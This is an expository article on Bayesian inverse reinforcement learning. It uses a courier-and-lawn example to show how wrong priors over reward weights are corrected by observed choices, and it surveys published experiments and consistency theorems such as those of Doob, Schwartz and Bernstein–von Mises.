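# Wrong priors in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and when data corrects them

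## Inferring rewards from behaviour with Bayes' rule

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what somebody wants from what they do. An observer watches a person make a series of choices and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions, under which those choices make sense. Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998. Rudolf Kálmán had posed a similar problem for control systems in 1964, and economists do much the same thing, which they call structural estimation.

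Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. The observer starts with a prior, which is how plausible they consider each reward function before seeing any evidence, and updates it on the observed choices to get a posterior. The prior is a guess and can be wrong. Whether the choices correct the error depends on how the prior is wrong and on a few other factors that have little to do with the prior.

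Route finding is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred from recorded trips how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the model has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million trips.

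### States, actions and values

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models behaviour as taking place in a Markov decision process, which has states (the situations a person can be in), actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The reward function R(s,a) gives the immediate payoff of taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, possibly at random. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes R as given and searches for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer R from observed behaviour.

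The link between the two is the optimal Q-value. Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. It satisfies the equation

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ],

where the expectation runs over the next state s′. A Q-value therefore includes consequences as well as the immediate payoff. An action that costs nothing now but leads somewhere bad has a low one.

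### The model of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir formulated the problem in Bayesian terms in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They wanted a distribution over reward functions because a typical set of observations contains too little information to single out one. Their model uses a prior P(R) and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions if R were the true reward.

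For the likelihood they assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward (and is not, say, taking odd actions in order to explore), and that the person's policy stays the same over time. Given R, each observed choice is then independent of the others, so the probabilities multiply. A single choice has probability

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s,a,R)).

Better actions are more likely, and the number α says by how much. Most later papers write β for it, as does everything from here on. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior as prior times likelihood:

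P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ [ exp(β Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ,R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(sᵢ,b,R)) ].

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b open to the person, so the probabilities add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir fold it into a single constant, although it changes with R. Choi and Kim write it out in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011). Their version is the Boltzmann choice model, named after the distribution of the same form in statistical physics, where β is the inverse temperature. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues explain in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a person with β = 0 acts completely at random, and that in the limit of infinite β the person always takes the best action. Researchers usually take β as known.

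Economists arrived at the formula earlier and call it the multinomial logit. Rawat and Rust explain that economists interpret the randomness differently. In the economists' account, the person always picks the best option, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best. If the hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look to the observer exactly like Boltzmann choices. The two models agree for a one-off decision but can differ for a sequence of decisions. In the economists' model, the value of a future state takes into account the hidden influences on later choices, whereas Ramachandran and Amir use Q*, which assumes perfect choices from the next step on.

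Researchers still use the 2007 model, with the denominator written out. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines a prior with the same Boltzmann likelihood to learn rewards from the raw screen images of Atari games. The main change is in the computation, because the posterior rarely has a closed form and researchers have to approximate it.

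A learner that has to act must reduce its posterior over rewards to a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss. Choi and Kim object that this mean includes many rewards that contradict the observed behaviour. In their example of a five-state chain, they observe the optimal action in every state. The optimal policy for the posterior mean still chooses the wrong action in one state under a Gaussian prior centred exactly on the true reward, and in two states under a uniform prior. They prefer the most probable reward, whose optimal policy chooses the right action in every state of the example.

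### The courier and the lawn

With many states, a separate reward for each becomes unwieldy. A common simplification makes the reward a weighted sum of features, measurable properties of a state or action:

R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + …

The observer knows the features φ and has to infer the reward weights w.

Suppose a courier delivers to the same building over and over. The pavement route takes 5 minutes and a shortcut across a lawn takes 3. Two features describe a route: the minutes it takes, and lawn crossed, which is 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the pavement. The weights w_time and w_lawn say how much each matters to this courier, and both will normally be negative. Each trip is a single decision with nothing after it, so the Q-value of a route is just its reward. The shortcut's value minus the pavement's is

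d = (3·w_time + w_lawn) − 5·w_time = w_lawn − 2·w_time.

With only two options the Boltzmann formula shrinks to

P(shortcut) = σ(β × d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero.

If w_time = −1, one unit of reward is worth one minute. A courier with w_lawn = −3 would walk up to three extra minutes to spare the grass. The shortcut saves only two, so d = −1, and this courier still takes it on 27% of trips with β = 1 and 5% with β = 3. A courier with w_lawn = −1 has d = +1 and takes the shortcut on 73% of trips with β = 1.

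Suppose the observer considers only these two possibilities, with β = 1, and gives the careful courier (−3) a prior probability of 10%. The courier takes the pavement once. That choice has probability 0.73 under −3 and 0.27 under −1, a ratio of about 2.7, so the probability of −3 rises from 10% to 23%. If the courier had crossed the lawn instead, that probability would have fallen to 4%. In the full problem, the observer knows neither weight, and the prior covers the whole plane of pairs (w_time, w_lawn).

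Real route data are messier, but the approach works on them. Barnes and colleagues fitted a linear reward with the 2007 likelihood to driving trips in a set of metropolitan areas, as one of their baselines, and it predicted the exact route 45% of the time. Choosing by expected travel time alone managed 40%. (They fitted one best reward, not a full posterior.)

### What the usual priors assume

The support of a prior is the set of reward weights for which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive prior probability. The definition uses neighbourhoods because a continuous prior gives any single value, such as exactly −3, probability zero, even if it gives positive probability to every range around that value. A prior has bounded support if its support fits inside some finite box.

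Ramachandran and Amir put their priors on the reward of each state, which amounts to the linear case with one on/off feature per state. The same families serve as priors on weights. Their paper lists these:

- Uniform on a cube. Each reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, and every value in that range is equally likely. They suggest it for an observer with no prior opinion. The support is bounded, so Rmax is itself an opinion. For an observer who does not want to name a limit they offer a flat density over all real numbers, which is "improper": its total is infinite, not one.
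- Gaussian, centred on zero. Most states have negligible rewards and large ones are rare. The density is positive everywhere, so the support is unbounded.
- Laplace, also centred on zero. It has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, so it expects more rewards close to nothing and finds the occasional very large one less surprising. The support is again unbounded. With this prior, and a complete record of an optimal policy, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm of 2000 returns.
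- Beta. This one is for planning problems, where most states have low or negative rewards and a few goal states have high ones. The density piles up at both ends of a bounded range. As printed, the range runs from 0 to Rmax, which leaves no room for the negative rewards in the paper's own motivation, and the density is symmetric, so it expects high rewards as often as low ones.
- Ising, a model from the physics of magnets. The priors above treat each state's reward as independent of the rest. The Ising prior links neighbouring states, with density proportional to exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)), where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs. With J negative, neighbours tend to have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir tried it on dungeon games, where a locked door stops mattering once the player has the treasure. The formula gives a proper distribution only if the rewards have a bounded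 range, because otherwise the exponent grows without limit.

A prior can also encode specific knowledge. For a simulated car race, Choi and Kim gave the weight for reaching the goal a prior mean of 1 and the weights for speed and for leaving the track prior means of 0, all with variance 1. This prior represents an observer who knows that the driver wants to finish but not how the driver likes to drive.

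The choice of prior family rules out some reward weights before we observe any deliveries. A uniform prior on w_lawn from −2 to 2 rules out the courier whose weight is −3, and the Beta prior as printed rules out any dislike of lawns.

### Two senses of a wrong prior

People who call a prior wrong can mean either of two things.

Calling a prior wrong may mean that it gives too little probability to the region around this person's actual weights, which are treated as fixed. Liu and Li (2015) use this sense in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*. They study a learner that repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, and measure the quality of its prior by p, the probability that the prior gives to the true model. They contrast this with the common practice of averaging a learner's performance over the prior itself, which assumes that the prior is correct. A learner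 that is certain of one model gets a perfect score on that average, whatever the truth is.

Calling a prior wrong can also mean that it misdescribes how weights vary across people. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) use this sense in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. The true parameters come from a distribution P, the learner assumes another distribution P′, and the error is the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Ramachandran and Amir rule out this error by assuming that the person's reward comes from a known prior.

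Choi and Kim tested such a mismatch in grid-world experiments. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian, then ran the 2007 method once with that Gaussian as its prior and once with a uniform prior. On a grid with 36 weights, the estimates were on average 0.86 away from the true weights with the matching prior and 3.27 away with the uniform one. However, the policies learned with the uniform prior had the smaller loss in value on that grid, 1.38 against 2.21.

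A prior can match a population and still give little probability to the true weights of the person observed. Suppose a delivery firm employs a hundred couriers, ninety with w_lawn = −1 and ten with w_lawn = −3. A prior of 90% and 10% matches the firm exactly, but if the observed courier is one of the ten, it gives the true weight a probability of only 10%. A prior of 50% and 50% is wrong about the firm, with a total variation distance of 0.4, but gives this courier's true weight a probability of 50%. When several people supply the data, the observer can also infer the population distribution. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) lets each recorded trajectory have its own weights, drawn from an unknown distribution.

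### Little probability and none

A prior that is wrong in the first sense may give the truth little probability or none. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that critics often complain that Bayesian methods need a prior that allows for the truth. Simchowitz and colleagues informally call a prior a "grain of truth" if it gives the truth any probability, however small.

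Two observers watch the careful courier, whose w_lawn is −3. One has a Gaussian prior on w_lawn with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior gives the interval from −3.1 to −2.9 a probability of about 0.0009, and −3 is in its support. The other observer has the uniform prior from −2 to 2, which has the same mean and nearly the same standard deviation (1.15) but gives that interval probability zero. The courier's reward is an excluded reward for the second observer because it and all values close to it lie outside the prior's support.

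The learner also cannot infer a reward that it cannot represent. The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions that the learner can represent, and here it contains only weighted sums of minutes and lawn crossed. If a courier avoids the grass only when it is wet, no pair of weights describes the courier's reward, whatever the prior over the weights.

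## How much data it takes to overcome a wrong prior

The observer who gave the careful courier a prior probability of 10% raised it to 23% after a single pavement trip. More pavement trips raise it further. A short calculation gives the number of trips needed to overcome a wrong prior, assuming that the prior gives the truth a nonzero probability and that people choose as the Boltzmann model describes.

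### Adding up the evidence

Take two candidates, the true reward weights w* and a rival w′. Dividing the posterior probability of the first by that of the second leaves only priors and likelihoods:

P(w* | data) / P(w′ | data) = P(w*) / P(w′) × ∏ᵢ [ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, w*) / P(aᵢ | sᵢ, w′) ].

Ratios of this kind are odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + Σᵢ ln [ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, w*) / P(aᵢ | sᵢ, w′) ].

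Each choice adds one term, its log-likelihood ratio. The term is positive if the choice was more probable under the true weights than under the rival, and negative if it was less probable. A single choice can go either way, but on average the sum rises, because the person is in fact choosing according to w*. The expected rise per choice is

KL = Σ_a P(a | s, w*) × ln [ P(a | s, w*) / P(a | s, w′) ].

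This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only if both sets of weights predict the same choice probabilities.

The prior enters the sum once, while the evidence enters again with every choice. After n choices the expected log-odds are the prior log-odds plus n × KL. They reach zero, where the truth and the rival are equally probable, at

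n = ln(prior odds against the truth) / KL.

This is the expected break-even point. It grows with the logarithm of the prior odds, so overcoming even an extreme prior takes only a moderate number of choices. It is also inversely proportional to the KL divergence, so many more choices are needed when each one provides weak evidence.

### Two routes of equal length

Suppose the courier now has two routes that take equally long, one across the lawn and one along the pavement, so only the lawn matters to the comparison. If a = −w_lawn is the courier's aversion to the lawn, the probability of taking the pavement is σ(β × a).

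The courier's true aversion to walking on grass is +1. The rival hypothesis is −1, which means the courier likes it. With β = 1, the courier takes the pavement with probability 0.731 if the aversion is +1 and 0.269 if it is −1. The ratio of these probabilities is e, so each pavement trip adds 1 nat to the log-odds in favor of the true hypothesis and each lawn trip subtracts 1. The average gain is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 nats per trip.

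An observer who gives the truth a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 starts with odds of 999 to 1 against it, or 6.9 nats, and breaks even after about 6.9 / 0.462 ≈ 15 trips. Reaching a posterior probability of 99% takes another 4.6 nats, or 25 trips in all. With a prior of 1 in a million, breaking even takes about 30 trips, and with a prior of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, about 500. As the prior probability approaches zero, the log-odds against the truth grow without limit, and at zero no number of trips is enough. With the same choice probabilities of 73% and 27%, the observer who started at 10% needs only about five trips to break even.

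These numbers are averages, and individual runs vary. In this example the posterior depends only on how far pavement trips outnumber lawn trips, and an observer starting from 1 in 1,000 needs a lead of seven. The chance of having that lead is 62% after 15 trips and 92% after 30. Luck can also push the posterior the wrong way, but an observer who starts with even odds has only about a 0.7% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong hypothesis.

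The evidence per trip matters much more than the prior odds. With β = 0.1, the courier chooses almost at random and takes the pavement on 52.5% of trips. The KL divergence falls to 0.005 nats, so the observer with the 1-in-1,000 prior needs about 1,380 trips instead of 15. For small β, the KL divergence is roughly β²/2, so halving β quadruples the number of trips needed. Lowering the prior a thousandfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, only doubled the number of trips.

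The number of trips also depends on how close the rival is to the truth. If β = 1 and the rival is a courier who is indifferent to the lawn (a = 0) rather than one who loves grass, the KL divergence drops to 0.111 nats and break-even rises to about 62 trips. If the rival's aversion is 0.9, break-even takes about 6,900 trips. Among several rivals, the one that takes the most trips to overcome is therefore one that has a lot of prior probability and predicts nearly the same behaviour as the truth. Such a rival does the least harm, at least for predicting these trips, because aversions of 0.9 and 1 imply pavement on 71.1% and 73.1% of them.

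Only informative situations help correct a wrong prior. If one delivery in ten offers a route across a lawn, the average KL divergence per delivery is a tenth as large, and the observer needs 150 deliveries instead of 15. If two sets of weights predict the same choices in every situation the observer sees, the KL divergence is zero and the data never change the prior odds between them.

### Weights on a continuous scale

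Most priors spread their probability over a continuous range of weights, where every value has others arbitrarily close to it, so there is no single rival for the truth to overtake. A more useful measure is how far the prior still pulls the estimate away from the truth after n choices.

Suppose the observer has a Gaussian prior on the aversion a, with mean m and standard deviation τ, and takes the most probable value as the estimate. The posterior is highest where its slope is zero, so the slope of the log-likelihood has to balance the slope of the log-prior. If the courier has taken the pavement on a fraction f of n trips, this happens where

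n × β × ( f − σ(βa) ) = ( a − m ) / τ².

The left side is how strongly the data pull the estimate towards the value that reproduces the observed fraction. The right side is how strongly the prior pulls the estimate towards m, and it does not grow with n.

Close to the truth this simplifies. The curvature of the log-likelihood, averaged per choice, is the Fisher information, which for a Boltzmann choice between two such routes is

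I = β² × p(1 − p),

where p is the true probability of taking the pavement. With β = 1 and p = 0.731, I is about 0.197. If f equals its expected value p, the balance gives approximately

estimate − truth ≈ ( m − truth ) / ( 1 + n × I × τ² ).

The error from the prior therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n once n is large. The sampling error, which depends on the trips the observer happens to see, is about 1/√(nI) and shrinks more slowly. With enough trips, the error from the prior becomes small relative to the sampling error, and the prior is then said to wash out.

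Suppose the true aversion is 1 and the prior mean is −2, so the observer initially believes the courier likes grass. The table gives solutions to the exact balance for two prior widths, assuming the courier takes the pavement on exactly the expected 73.1% of trips.

| Trips | Estimate, prior standard deviation 0.5 | Estimate, prior standard deviation 2 | Sampling error of the choices alone |
|---|---|---|---|
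| 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 | – |
| 10 | −0.90 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

After ten trips, the observer with the narrow prior still believes that the courier likes the lawn, while the estimate of the observer with the wide prior is already off by less than the sampling error. Reducing the prior's pull on the estimate to below 0.1 takes about 580 trips if the prior's standard deviation is 0.5, and about 36 if it is 2.

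An earlier example falls between these two. One observer of the careful courier had a Gaussian prior on w_lawn with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the true weight was −3. If that observer knows that w_time = −1 and watches the original choice between the 5-minute pavement and the 3-minute shortcut, the equations here apply with τ = 1, and the pull falls below 0.1 after about 144 trips.

### False confidence costs more than a false centre

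The formula for the pull squares the prior's standard deviation but not the distance between the prior mean and the truth. Moving the prior mean from −2 to −5 doubles that distance and, with a standard deviation of 2, raises the number of trips needed from 36 to 73. Keeping the mean at −2 and halving the standard deviation to 1 raises it from 36 to 144.

Translating the prior into imaginary observations helps show why. A Gaussian prior has about the same effect as 1/(I × τ²) extra trips by a courier whose aversion is m. A standard deviation of 2 amounts to 1.3 imaginary trips, and a standard deviation of 0.5 to about 20. Real trips must far outnumber the imaginary ones before the average settles near the truth. An observer who is badly wrong but unsure has only a couple of imaginary trips to outweigh.

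The comparison also depends on the prior's shape. The slope of a Gaussian log-prior gets steeper as the estimate moves away from the mean, so the prior counteracts the data most strongly when it is most wrong. The slope of a Laplace log-prior is constant on each side of its centre. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a centre at −2, it takes about 141 trips to bring the pull of a Laplace prior below 0.1, compared with 580 for a Gaussian. Moving the centre to −20 would not change the Laplace figure.

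*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes a related point about learners that must learn how often people reward a task in a given situation. A stronger prior helps them only if its designer was right. If the prior has finite strength, the learner converges to the true frequency, but it makes mistakes before it gets there. The same is true of the courier's observer. Although 580 trips is not many for a delivery firm, a robot that acts on the observer's estimate would walk on lawns for the first few dozen trips.

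### Reliable people reveal signs but not sizes

Error-free choices are best for learning whether the courier likes or dislikes the lawn, but not for learning how much. For a true aversion of 1, the next table gives the expected number of trips until the right sign, starting from a prior of 1 in 1,000, becomes as probable as the rival value of −1, and the number until the sampling error of the estimated aversion falls to 0.1.

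| β | Pavement trips | Trips to settle the sign | Trips to measure the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,380 | 40,100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 15 | 510 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 3 | 250 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 | 22,000 |

The sign gets easier to learn as β rises. The size gets easier to learn until β reaches about 2.4, then harder, because beyond that point p(1 − p) falls faster than β² grows.

With β = 10, a courier crosses the lawn about once in 22,000 trips if their aversion is 1, and about once in 485 million if it is 2. Suppose an observer has seen 1,000 pavement trips in a row. The probability of such a run is 0.1% for an aversion of 0.5, 96% for an aversion of 1, and almost exactly 100% for an aversion of 2. The observer can therefore practically rule out 0.5, but can hardly distinguish between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 20. Between 1 and 20, the posterior keeps the shape of the prior, so if the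 prior was wrong about the size of the aversion, a thousand more pavement trips will not correct it.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, encounter this limit in a related problem. Their observer watches a learner repeatedly choose among several options with uncertain payoffs, and tries to infer how much better the learner believes its favourite is than the others. Once the learner has settled on the favourite, very different beliefs lead to practically the same choices, so they use only rounds in which the learner is still exploring. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes deterministic demonstrators from its theory, on the grounds that the randomness of the choices makes the reward identifiable.

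A reliable courier's choices can still reveal the size of an aversion when the options are close in value. Suppose the pavement takes a minute longer than the lawn, and the observer knows that w_time is −1. The courier with an aversion of 1 is then indifferent and takes each route half the time. With β = 10, each trip gives about 5,500 times as much information about the aversion as a trip between routes of equal length. The observer also has to know β, because choices depend on the weights only through the product β × w. A courier with twice the aversion and half the β would behave identically on the routes of equal length.

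### Experiments that vary the prior

Published experiments that deliberately use a wrong prior are hard to find. Researchers more often pick one prior and keep it. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) used samples from the posterior to compute how much worse than optimal a learned policy might be. They assumed a uniform prior throughout and left the effects of other priors to future work.

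Ramachandran and Amir used a mildly wrong prior in their main experiments. They drew the true rewards from a Gaussian but ran the inference with a uniform prior, on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The estimated rewards were still substantially closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm, and the learned policies lost less value.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) compared Ising, Gaussian and uniform priors on adventure games, which they generated by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior gave significantly better estimates of the rewards. This fits the view of a prior as a set of imaginary observations, since a prior that correctly links neighbouring states lets evidence about one state inform estimates for the others. The result shows that a fitting prior can improve the estimates, but not how quickly data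 make up for a poor one, because they varied the size of the game and not the number of observed choices.

#### Six priors over reward rankings

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, directly tested recovery from a wrong prior, using people's facial reactions as evidence. Seventeen participants watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car, and the participants' pay depended on its score. A neural network learned to predict, from a few seconds of facial expression and head movement, which of the three rewards the taxi had just received.

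The learner then has to work out which object brings which reward. Three objects and three rewards allow six rankings, so there are six hypotheses. After each event, the learner looks up the reward each ranking assigns to the object involved and uses the network's probability for that reward as the ranking's likelihood.

Cui and colleagues tried six priors of four kinds. One kind was uniform. The other three put a chosen probability on one ranking (the correct one, its exact reverse, or the second-best) and divided the rest equally among the remaining five. The second-best ranking correctly puts the passenger first but swaps the roadblock and the parked car. They ran 100 repetitions with each prior, drawing events at random from recordings held out of the training data.

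In four of the six cases, the inference recovered the true ranking after enough events. The hardest prior to recover from put 0.9 on the second-best ranking, even though that ranking is nearly right and the reverse ranking is as wrong as possible.

A prior of 0.9 on the second-best ranking leaves 0.02 for the true one, so the odds against the truth are 45 to 1, or 3.8 nats. A prior of 0.9 on the reverse ranking would produce the same odds. The courier in the earlier example, with β = 1, would make up 3.8 nats in about eight trips. Overcoming the prior on the second-best ranking takes longer here because each event adds so little evidence. When the taxi picks up a passenger, the true and second-best rankings predict the same reward, so the event adds nothing. Only collisions can separate the two rankings, and people react to both kinds of collision in much the same way. When Cui and colleagues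 plotted how often each facial gesture occurred around each kind of event, the patterns for losing 1 point and losing 5 were strikingly similar.

The learner sometimes failed to separate the same two rankings even without a biased prior. In a small live trial with ten new observers, it started from a uniform prior, and in three of the ten sessions the probability was concentrated on both the best and second-best rankings. This mistake is tolerable for the taxi, since it would pursue passengers under either ranking.

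Small samples may not be the whole explanation. The likelihood here comes from a trained network, and if the network systematically misclassifies one kind of collision as the other, the average log-likelihood ratio can be zero or negative, in which case more events would not help. Cui and colleagues observe that giving more weight to the network's predictions makes the inference converge faster. This multiplies every term in the log-odds sum by a constant greater than one, so break-even comes sooner, but unlucky runs and systematic errors are magnified by the same factor. They found the inference generally sensitive to the prior and recommend a uniform one unless another can be justified. They obtained these results from recorded reactions to a taxi with a fixed policy, and they expect the dynamics to differ when the taxi learns as it drives.

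#### A wrong assumption about variance

Petriconi and colleagues varied a different prior: the observer's assumption about how uncertain the watched learner initially was about each option. The observer uses this assumption to infer the learner's beliefs from its choices. In simulations with four options and 2,000 rounds, they multiplied the assumed prior variance of one option by 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4 and left the learner's actual prior unchanged. They gave the observer the learner's exact choice probabilities, so any error had to come from the wrong assumption. With the correct variance, the error was zero.

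With a wrong variance, the errors were largest early on and generally shrank as observations accumulated. This is because prior and data add, as in the Gaussian example. For independent options, the learner's precision about an option (one divided by the variance) is the prior precision plus a term that grows each time the learner tries it. If the payoff noise has variance 1 and the true prior variance is also 1, an observer who assumes a prior variance of 0.25 computes a variance of 0.071 after ten tries, when the correct figure is 0.091. After 100 tries the figures are 0.0096 and 0.0099. The mistake therefore fades faster for options the learner tries more often. A wrong variance for the best option caused the largest errors, because every comparison in the analysis involves that option.

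#### Flattening a misleading prior

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) comes closest to testing false confidence. A robot arm learns weights for features such as its distance from a person, a laptop or a stove. It starts with ten demonstrations, then repeatedly shows two movements and asks which one the person prefers. The posterior from the demonstrations is the prior for the questions. In the simulations, the demonstrator ignored one or two features, so the demonstrations gave the robot a misleading belief about those features.

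The standard method keeps this belief and uses the answers to correct it. Merker and colleagues propose editing the prior first. Their method keeps the information from the demonstrations about the features the person attended to. It sets the precision to zero on the features the person seems to have neglected, which amounts to deleting the imaginary observations about them. It also pulls the weights of irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, towards zero.

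The measure of success was the true reward of the movements that the robot ranked highest. The edited prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions. A version that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero performed better than the standard method but worse than the edited prior, which suggests that much of the gain came from removing the misleading belief. The edited prior also led to significantly better rewards in a study where twelve people answered ten questions per task.

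In a kitchen test with a real robot arm carrying a knife, the standard method had recovered after ten questions when the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, but not when they had neglected the distance to the stove or to a cat on the counter. In those two cases, the robot still carried the knife closer to the neglected object than it did with the edited prior. Merker and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the available movements, which varied widely in blade direction but seldom stayed clear of both the cat and the stove. Comparisons from which the robot could learn to balance those two distances were therefore rarer.

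Flattening the prior does harm when the diagnosis is wrong. In some simulations, the robot wrongly classed a feature as neglected and reset its weight to zero, although it had learned that weight correctly from the demonstrations. The robot then made worse choices until the answers had supplied enough information to replace what it had discarded.

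## What the convergence theorems guarantee

The calculations so far compared the truth with one rival at a time, or tracked a single estimate along a line. A prior usually covers many possible weights, and the observer wants the whole posterior to concentrate near the true ones. Statisticians call a posterior consistent at a given truth if the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of that truth, however small, tends to 1 as data accumulate.

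A courier choosing between two routes is statistically equivalent to a coin with an unknown bias. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that the posterior for a coin is consistent exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every open interval around the true bias. The same holds for smooth models with finitely many parameters, where the posterior is consistent if and only if the true parameter value is in the prior's support. So if both observers of the careful courier know w_time, the one with the Gaussian prior will eventually find the weight of −3, but the one with the uniform prior from −2 to 2 never will, because that prior excludes −3.

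### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved the first general consistency theorem in 1949. He assumed that the true parameters are drawn from the observer's prior and that the observations are then generated independently from those parameters. If different parameters always give different data distributions, then with probability 1 the posterior concentrates on the true parameters. The theorem doesn't require smoothness or limit the number of parameters.

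*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The posterior mean of any quantity is a martingale, so the observer's best forecast of tomorrow's estimate is today's estimate. Martingales of this kind converge to the estimate the observer would hold after infinitely many observations. Those observations determine the true parameters, because long-run frequencies give the choice probabilities, which in turn give the parameters.

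In Doob's theorem, "with probability 1" means probability under the prior. The posterior may still fail to converge to some true parameter values, as long as the prior gives the set of those values probability zero. For example, a prior that puts all its probability on one value meets the theorem's conditions, but its posterior cannot converge to any other value. Miller replies that if there are finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the true values at which the posterior fails have zero total volume. But he concedes that the theorem doesn't show whether any particular value is among them.

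Doob's theorem therefore offers little protection against a wrong prior, because that same prior determines which true values the guarantee covers. The theorem holds for the observer whose prior is uniform from −2 to 2, but the careful courier belongs to the set of prior probability zero that the guarantee excludes.

### Schwartz's theorem

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz proved a theorem about one fixed truth, with no assumption that it came from the prior. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, states it with two conditions:

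- The prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth. A KL neighbourhood of size δ contains all the parameters whose KL divergence from the truth is below δ nats.
- Statistical tests can tell the truth from its rivals. For any neighbourhood U of the truth, there must be a rule that looks at n observations and decides between the truth and everything outside U, with error probabilities that go to zero as n grows. The rule has to work for all the rivals outside U at once.

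If both conditions hold, and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior probability of U tends to 1.

The reason is a race between two exponentials. Write L(w) for the likelihood of all the data under w divided by their likelihood under the truth. Then

P(outside U | data) = ∫ over w outside U of L(w) dP(w) / ∫ over all w of L(w) dP(w).

Weights in a KL neighbourhood of size δ lose less than δ nats per observation on average, so the denominator stays above roughly exp(−nδ) times the prior probability of that neighbourhood. The tests ensure that the numerator shrinks like exp(−nc), where c depends on U but not on δ. Since the first condition holds for every δ, we can choose δ smaller than c, and the ratio goes to zero. The prior probability of the neighbourhood is only a fixed factor, as the prior odds were against a single rival, but the argument fails if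 it is zero.

In a smooth model with a few weights, KL neighbourhoods are much like ordinary ones. For a courier with an aversion of 1, β = 1 and two routes of equal length, the aversions within 0.001 nats of the truth run from about 0.9 to 1.1. Every KL neighbourhood contains an ordinary interval around the truth, so it is enough for the truth to be in the prior's support.

Schwartz's condition on the prior is sufficient but not necessary for consistency. Kleijn gives an example in which the data fall in an interval of known width but unknown position. Any shifted interval excludes some values that the true interval contains, so the KL divergence is infinite for every wrong position. No prior can then meet the condition, but the posterior is still consistent. This problem doesn't arise in the Boltzmann model as long as β is finite, because every action then has positive probability.

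The assumption of independent observations matters more for demonstrations. It fits separate deliveries with randomly chosen routes, but successive states of one long trajectory depend on each other. Kleijn extends the theorem to dependent data. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) has a version that replaces the tests with direct requirements on the average log-likelihood. This average must converge as data accumulate, and outside any neighbourhood of the truth it must stay clearly below its value at the truth. The condition on the prior is the same as Schwartz's.

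### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Consistency concerns where the posterior ends up. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes its shape once there are enough data. Under the theorem's conditions, the posterior gets ever closer, in total variation distance, to a normal distribution

N( ŵ, (n × I)⁻¹ ),

where ŵ is the maximum likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior, and I is the Fisher information at the truth (a matrix if there are several weights). The prior does not appear in the limit. Two observers who start from different priors, both of which meet the conditions, end up with nearly the same posterior, including its width. After 1,000 trips between equally long routes with β = 1, both have roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07. A region with 95% posterior probability also contains the truth in about 95% of repeated data sets.

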